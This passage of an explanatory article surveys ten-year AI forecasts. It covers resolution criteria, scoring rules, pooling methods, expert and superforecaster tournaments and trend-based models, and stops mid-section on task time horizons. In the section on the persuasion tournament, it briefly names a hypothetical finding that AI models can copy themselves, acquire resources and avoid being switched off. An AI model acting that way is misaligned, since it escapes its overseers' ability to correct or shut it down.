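# Ten-year forecasts of AI capabilities and the problem of very small probabilities

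## What ten-year AI forecasts and very small probabilities are

A ten-year AI forecast is someone's probability that a stated event in artificial intelligence, or a consequence of it, will happen in the next decade. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and members of the public all make such forecasts. The events range from a particular score on a test to the automation of all work or the death of everyone alive. The probabilities range from near certainty to less than one in a billion.

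In an invented example, one forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be able to do nearly all office work within ten years. Another gives a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will kill everyone in the same period. What would make either forecast right?

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was right or wrong. If the decade passes, people still do the office work, and everyone is alive, that outcome is consistent with both forecasters' numbers, but also with 5% for the office work and one in a hundred for the catastrophe. If AI does take over the office work, the first forecaster can still point out that things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Readers therefore have to judge a probability by how the forecaster's other predictions turned out or by the quality of the reasoning behind it.

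### The parts of a usable forecast

A forecast that anyone can check later needs an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, meaning a written rule for deciding whether the event happened. People often leave out the rule. "A 30% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2036" has the other three parts, but two readers could look at the same economy in 2036 and disagree about whether AI had transformed it.

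The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, wrote a fuller version for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. One question asked when a single, publicly known AI system would meet four tests. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, against judges doing their best to expose it. It had to answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster's date was 2060, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

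Criteria like these can be checked, but they can miss the idea they are meant to capture. AI could do half the world's work, and the question would still be open if nobody had trained that same system on an old video game. The alternative is to rely on people's judgment, as in another XPT question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. That fits the idea better, but the forecaster has to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress.

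Judged questions are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the same institute began a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, quoted in a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a probability, although it was a predicted share of panelists. An expert certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would give almost no chance to "rapid" winning a majority. The institute later restored the original wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

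### How the definition changes the number

The most quoted target is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. A more detailed definition listed several ways to qualify, such as being able to do, at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. But Muehlhauser later conceded, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

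The main alternatives to it compare machines with human workers. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same term but set a higher standard, requiring unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked some of them instead about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

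LEAP's definition of AGI is narrower because it excludes physical work, but it sets a stricter standard for non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercial system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that such a system exists.

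| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | Hadshar |
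| XPT superforecasters, 2022–23 | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022–23 | World output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

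The strangest result is the 69-year gap between the even-odds dates in the first two rows. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they point out that the two sets of questions differed in other ways. For instance, respondents who got the occupations version first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Wording mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

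The superforecasters' growth forecast comes from a survey conducted after the tournament, which defined transformative AI by that growth rate. Karnofsky had meant the term to be less demanding than AGI, since AI might transform the world through science alone, but defining it as a growth rate made it more demanding than AGI. The same superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than their 3.8% for 2070. These forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The difference is only 0.8 percentage points, but it is a reason not to read much precision into low probabilities.

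Definitions based on capability and those based on growth can give different results in short-range forecasts too. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2026) compares forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run baseline.

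All this makes headline dates hard to compare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. That is a much narrower event than LEAP's AGI, so the 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts many published forecasts under one shared definition, though its author admits that some of them don't quite fit it.

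### What the probability means

The probability of a one-time event is a degree of belief. Somebody who gives a milestone a 30% chance should think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milestone is reached. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either being wrong.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and its base rate, which is how often the event happened among them. Very few start-ups become the next Google, so a founder who predicts it needs strong evidence to overcome the low starting probability. For AI, the reference class is hard to choose. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers several. One treats this century as one among all the centuries of human existence, which gives a chance between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 that it is the most important. Another uses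 the years and resources that people have put into building AI without success so far, which gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The events differ somewhat, but both calculations are attempts to estimate how surprising transformative AI would be before anyone looks at the technology, and the 8% estimate is at least 80 times the first.

Calibration and discrimination can be measured once a forecaster has made many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 10% of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate the difference in *Calibeating* with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another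 says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the second forecaster's 50% days, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who knows nothing about weather can even follow a known procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

### Scoring an ordinary forecast

A score combines both properties in one number. For an event that either happens (*y* = 1) or doesn't (*y* = 0), and a forecast probability *p*, the two standard scores are:

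Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Log score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better on both measures. If the milestone in the 30% forecast about office work arrives, the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the log score is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. If it doesn't arrive, the Brier score is 0.09 and the log score is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. In the rain example, the first forecaster averages a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, a difference that calibration doesn't measure.

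Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone believes 30% but says 10% to sound hard-headed. Given that belief, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Saying 30% would have given 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The honest forecast also has the better expected log score, 0.61 compared with 0.76. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, and these two scores differ most at very small probabilities.

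### Odds and orders of magnitude

Percentages work badly for very small chances. One in a million is 0.0001% and one in a billion is 0.0000001%, which most readers will find hard to tell apart. It helps to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. One in a million is three orders of magnitude more likely than one in a billion, just as 50% is 1,000 times more likely than one in 2,000. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and the chance of 30 in a row is about one in a billion.

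Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and one in a billion is odds of 1 to 999,999,999. Odds make the effect of evidence easy to calculate. If an observation is ten times more likely when the event is coming than when it isn't, it multiplies the odds by ten. One such observation raises odds of 3 to 7 to 30 to 7, or about 81%. Starting from one in a billion, reaching even odds takes nine independent observations of this strength. Someone who gives an event a probability of one in a billion is therefore claiming to know a great deal already.

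Forecasters have published very small probabilities for AI catastrophes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a one in 10,000 chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a one in a million chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by then.

These differences matter because so many people could die. The expected number of deaths is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone comes to 8 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. These figures are averages, since either everyone dies or no one does. A government that weighs risks by expected deaths would treat the first risk as minor and the second as serious, even though no one can directly observe the thousandfold difference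 in probability.

### Why these forecasts are hard to check

A ten-year question gives one result, which a forecaster who starts today will get in late 2036. By then the technology, the methods and quite possibly the forecaster's own views will have changed. Asking fifty questions at once provides fewer than fifty independent tests, because fast or slow progress in AI would push most of the answers the same way. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, or on whether superforecasters remain more accurate than other forecasters at that range.

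Forecasters can almost never test a probability of one in a billion against outcomes. A calibrated forecaster would need to make a billion separate forecasts of that kind to expect one of the events to happen, and writing them down at one per second would take about 32 years. A decade in which the event doesn't happen is almost equally likely whether its probability was one in a billion, one in a million or one in a thousand.

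People draw very different lessons from this. Some would pool the judgement of many forecasters and experts, in the hope that individual errors cancel out. Others prefer to extend measured trends or build explicit models, because a critic can at least inspect the assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to set estimates of extinction risk aside. Defenders of extremely small probabilities answer that some events really are that unlikely, and that good reasons can show it without a billion trials. Opponents reply that the reasoning behind any tiny number might contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake is usually far bigger than the number itself. Much of the disagreement depends on evidence about how past AI forecasts turned out, how people handle tiny numbers, and how much we can learn from scoring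 forecasts of very rare events.

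## The case for pooling the judgement of forecasters and experts

Anyone forecasting AI ten years ahead has to rely on judgement somewhere, even if only in choosing which past cases to compare AI with. People who favour pooling try to improve that judgement by drawing on many informed people. They ask each person to start from a base rate, adjust it for the case at hand and revise the estimate as news comes in, and then they combine the answers.

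An example with invented numbers shows how a forecaster might estimate the chance that an AI accident will kill at least 50 people in the next ten years. The forecaster lists 20 earlier technologies, finds that four of them had an accident that bad in a comparable decade, and starts from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then adjusts for evidence specific to AI. Perhaps companies are putting AI in charge of power grids, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if such an accident is coming than if it isn't. The odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. After that, the forecaster lowers the estimate a little with each quiet year and raises it after a near miss. Another forecaster would pick different technologies and interpret the news differently, so the last step is to combine several forecasters' estimates.

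Much of the evidence for pooling judgement comes from forecasting tournaments funded in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Training in probability and working in teams both made participants more accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one of those years, and they stayed accurate over several years. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris that in some domains ordinary people did as well as experts or better (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). But the tournament questions were about geopolitics over short periods, so anyone who argues for pooling has to assume that the same practices help with ten-year forecasts of AI.

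### How combining cancels error

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while the average of their forecasts, 30%, scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the two forecasters average 0.13 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09. The averaged forecast does better by 0.04 either way. Its Brier score always equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps more when they disagree more. One of the forecasters may still beat the average, but relying on that forecaster instead would require knowing in advance which one it will be.

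The gain also depends on whether people make different mistakes. If each forecast has an error of typical size *s*, and the errors are unbiased and independent, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of *s*/√*n*. Twenty-five forecasters together would have a fifth of the error of one. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the formula becomes:

typical error of the average = *s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

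If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to 61% of one person's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 55%. Beyond the first dozen or so, extra forecasters add little unless they think differently from the others.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgements. People who forecast AI read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. In one LEAP survey, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that the best model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts of between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026.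 On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth the panel expected by December had happened by early May, even though three very different groups had closely agreed on the forecast.

Still, asking one expert is worse than pooling several experts' judgements. On questions where LEAP panelists gave a range as well as a best guess, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers made up 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. A minister who consults only one adviser therefore misses about half of the uncertainty, even if that adviser is candid about their own.

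### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

How to combine the answers matters little when they are close together and a great deal when one of them is tiny. Take five forecasts of the same event: 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and one in a billion. Their mean is 7.2%, and their median, the middle forecast, is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability into odds, multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

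pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄ × *o*₅)^(1/5), where *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The answer converts back to a probability of 0.17%, or about one in 585. The mean of the same five forecasts is 42 times as high. The table keeps the first four forecasts and changes only the fifth.

| Fifth forecast | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7.2% | 5% | 2.6% |
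| One in a million | 7.2% | 5% | 0.68% |
| One in a billion | 7.2% | 5% | 0.17% |

The mean and the median hardly depend on which tiny number the fifth person chose, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of four each time that number falls by a factor of a thousand. Without the fifth person, the three methods give 9%, 7.5% and 5.8%, and few decisions would depend on the choice between them.

The best method depends on why the fifth forecaster is so confident. If they know that the event needs a factory nobody can build in time, their information is decisive, and the geometric mean gives it weight. But if they carelessly typed a lot of zeros to mean "basically no", they have cut the group's estimate by a factor of 34 for no good reason. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters think.

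The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can never be lower than the highest forecast divided by the number of forecasters. If one person in a panel of 169 says 1%, the mean is at least one in 16,900, even if the other 168 all say one in a billion. So a pooled mean of one in a billion is possible only if every forecaster gives an extremely low probability.

Averaging can also waste evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters have each seen a different, independent clue that triples the odds. Both say 75%, so the arithmetic and geometric means are also 75%. Someone who had seen both clues would triple the odds twice, to 9 to 1, and say 90%. Murphy and colleagues cite a similar mathematical result, that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Some researchers therefore push pooled forecasts further from 50%, which is risky with tiny probabilities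 because it makes them even smaller.

LEAP mostly reports medians, which do well in many settings. It uses means when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%. But a median can leave out information that matters to someone planning for extremes. In a survey from June and July 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

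### How the tournament and the surveys work

In the XPT, superforecasters worked for four months in 2022 alongside specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions with horizons of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then moved into mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they saw the arguments of another mixed team before making their final forecasts.

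The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so persuading someone to adopt a bad forecast was not supposed to earn a reward. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they also rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had explored this approach.

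LEAP uses repeated surveys instead of the long debates. It sends out five or six questions a month and will repeat old ones to see who has changed their mind. Its first three surveys included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

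The large surveys of AI researchers reach far more specialists, mostly people who have published at leading conferences, but they usually ask each person only once and pay the same regardless of how accurate the forecasts are. Their results also depend on who replies. Murphy and colleagues note that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, researchers in theoretical AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's effects.

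LEAP has this problem too. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave the first group less weight and the second more, and the main results barely changed. This is more reassuring about effective altruism than about the laboratories, because weighting works only if the few employees who answered think like the many who didn't, and employees with the most inside knowledge may be the least free to answer.

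### What the LEAP panel expects

In LEAP's latest forecast of AGI, from the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the median forecast gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Allowing for the other 20%, the chance is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

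The next survey ran from 19 May to 10 June and asked about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as an AI-related event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate probabilities for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and one where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

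| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summed this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates. For 2030, the date closest to a ten-year forecast, the increase is more than twelvefold. If the probability under moderate progress falls between those for the other two scenarios, the median expert's overall probability for 2030 should be between one in 1,250 and one in 100. In 2022, a different group, the XPT superforecasters, gave nearly the same event a probability of one in 10,000. The pooled estimate was therefore 8 to 100 times higher after four years and a change of panel.

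Panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

### Four months of debate and little agreement

If two honest and well-informed people disagree, each has some reason to move towards the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the XPT did not materially change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuading people. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

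The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. One camp put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two camps understood each other's arguments well but had hardly converged. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one it found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave that a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

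Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried camp put the chance of a wider group of disasters within the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

When two camps disagree this much, the pooled forecast depends heavily on who is included. Weighting the two camps equally gives about 12.6% if we take the mean of 25% and 0.1%, or about 1.8% if we take the geometric mean of their odds, and no participant believed either figure.

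Defenders of pooling can reply that averaging is useful because forecasters disagree. If the sceptics had moved towards the majority out of politeness, the average would have contained less information. Short-range results also give little reason to drop either group. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

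Events may also bring experts and superforecasters closer together when debate does not. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. Impact is easier to agree on than extinction, since new models give forecasters new information every few weeks, but this is still the best evidence that the two groups can learn from the same facts.

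### When the question misleads everyone

Averaging can't remove an error caused by the question. Grace and colleagues got incompatible dates for machines doing every task (2047) and every occupation (2116), and asking ten thousand more researchers would only have made those dates more precise. Answers about risk varied less with the wording, with between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is good evidence that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

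LEAP's designers try to limit the problem with detailed resolution criteria and background data, but longer questions are also easier to misread. They dropped one about AI in schools because so many panelists had misunderstood it. The question about panelists' votes, which produced the institute's mistaken 23% probability of "rapid" progress, ran to more than three pages. Even a careful answer to it can differ from the panelist's own probability of rapid progress. For example, a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance might expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The share this panelist expects is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having answered as if the question asked for a plain probability. Correcting the report couldn't fix this, because nobody knows how many others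 did the same.

Researchers at the institute gave three replies. First, people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the researchers can at least score and reward forecasts of the panel's votes. Second, asking about the votes separates a panelist's own stubborn opinion from what the rest of the group is likely to conclude. Third, each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so one bad item out of 18 changed little. The third reply is fair to the report as a whole, but this question was one of the few about AI progress in general and the one people were most likely to quote.

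Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. The institute answered that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so they could choose "slow" even if they expected less progress. It added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If informed people disagree about what AI can already do, some of their disagreement about 2030 comes from that.

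Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. The defence of publishing them is that officials already act on unstated guesses about these risks, and published numbers give them something definite to disagree with. Karger compares the XPT to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s, but those forecasters find out within a year or so how accurate they were.

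## The case for trend extrapolation and explicit models

When a panel's median moves from 1% to 5%, it is hard to tell which belief changed. An explicit model makes this easy because the forecaster starts from measurable quantities, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, and writes down every step from there to the forecast. Anyone who thinks one input is wrong can replace only that input and rerun the calculation.

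The researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With the newer figures, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress.

A model also keeps forecasters from relying too much on what feels plausible. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, but people asked for a direct guess tend to pick a lower number. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecasters with the best records on AI capabilities got them largely by believing graphs of such trends. The same people did worse on politics and culture, where extrapolation often can't be used or gives the wrong answer. So this approach is better for forecasting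 AI capabilities than for forecasting AI's effects on society.

### Semi-informative priors

The simplest of these models uses almost no information about AI. Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, adapts the sunrise problem, the problem of estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson estimates how likely researchers are to keep failing to build AGI, given that they have failed every year since 1956.

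Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* lists four inputs: a start date, a definition of one "trial", the chance that the first trial succeeds, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the chance of success on later trials. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of 1 in *N*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*).

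Take one trial a year and a first-trial chance of 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. For the year after that it is 370/371, and so on. Over ten years the fractions cancel:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. According to an Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson preferred a first-trial chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 was hard to justify.

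| Chance on the first trial | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% |

For this formula to give a ten-year chance of one in a billion, the first-trial chance would have to be about one in ten billion. Seventy years of failure are far too few to justify such a small number, so a forecast that low needs another kind of argument, such as a model that multiplies the chances of many required steps.

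A year is an odd unit for a trial, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort and by computing power. Suppose the next ten years will contain as much AI research as the last 70, which requires effort to grow by about 7% a year. If one trial is a seventieth of the work done so far, the decade contains 70 trials instead of ten, and the chance rises to 70/439, or 16%. Or suppose the computing power behind the largest AI systems has doubled 70 times since 1956 and will now double every six months. If each doubling is a trial, the decade contains 20 trials and the chance is 20/389, about 5%. These growth figures are illustrations, and both calculations keep the first-trial chance at 1 in 300, although a different chance might be appropriate for a different kind of trial.

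Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's central estimate of 8% by 2036 drew on all three kinds of trial. Counting trials by effort instead of by years also makes the start date less important. If people had been trying to build AGI for 10,000 years, counting by years would give only about a one in 1,000 chance of success in the next ten. But Karnofsky points out that the coming decades would still contain a large share of all the research and computing ever devoted to AGI.

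One commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because nothing in AI research clearly counts as a "first trial". That seems too harsh for a method meant only to provide a starting point. A more practical weakness is that the formula counts only failures as evidence. With one trial a year, it gave a ten-year chance of 2.68% at the end of 2020 and gives 2.64% at the end of 2026, so the estimate fell slightly over six years of rapid progress.

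### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used more information about the technology. Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford enough computing power to train a machine as capable as a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

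Cotra began with the brain's speed, roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much training a machine would need. A person grows up in about a billion seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations. A machine that had to repeat all of evolution would need about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how artificial neural networks learn.

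Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing needed, so Cotra lowered the requirement a little for each future year. She then projected how much computing the best-funded project could buy, given falling chip prices and rising budgets. The forecast date is when a project can first buy as much computing as it needs, and the median was 2050.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal in a calculation like this. Suppose a project needs a billion times more effective computing than it has, which is about 30 doublings, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets together double its computing every year. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, the project gains 1.4 doublings a year and reaches its target in 21 years. If they double every eight months, it gains 2.5 doublings a year and reaches its target in 12 years.

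Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in a discussion there that Cotra got the rate of algorithmic progress wrong and the other inputs more or less right. Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available and rounded its figure down, but even rounding up would have given a date far too late. Another participant suspected that social pressure had kept the forecast respectable. In a later update, Cotra made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. Nobody can prove or disprove the suspicion, because readers can check a model's numbers but can't see which others the modeller considered.

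### METR's time horizon

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate the performance of AI systems directly. METR times human experts on tasks that take from a second to many hours, and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the 80% version, which LEAP asked about, gives shorter horizons but the same exponential shape. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the measure is attractive because human working time puts easy and hard tests on one scale, whereas AI systems master most tests too quickly for any one of them to show a long trend.

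METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. After it revised the test, the pace looked more like tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Over ten years, small differences in doubling time become enormous:

growth in ten years = 2^(120/doubling time in months)

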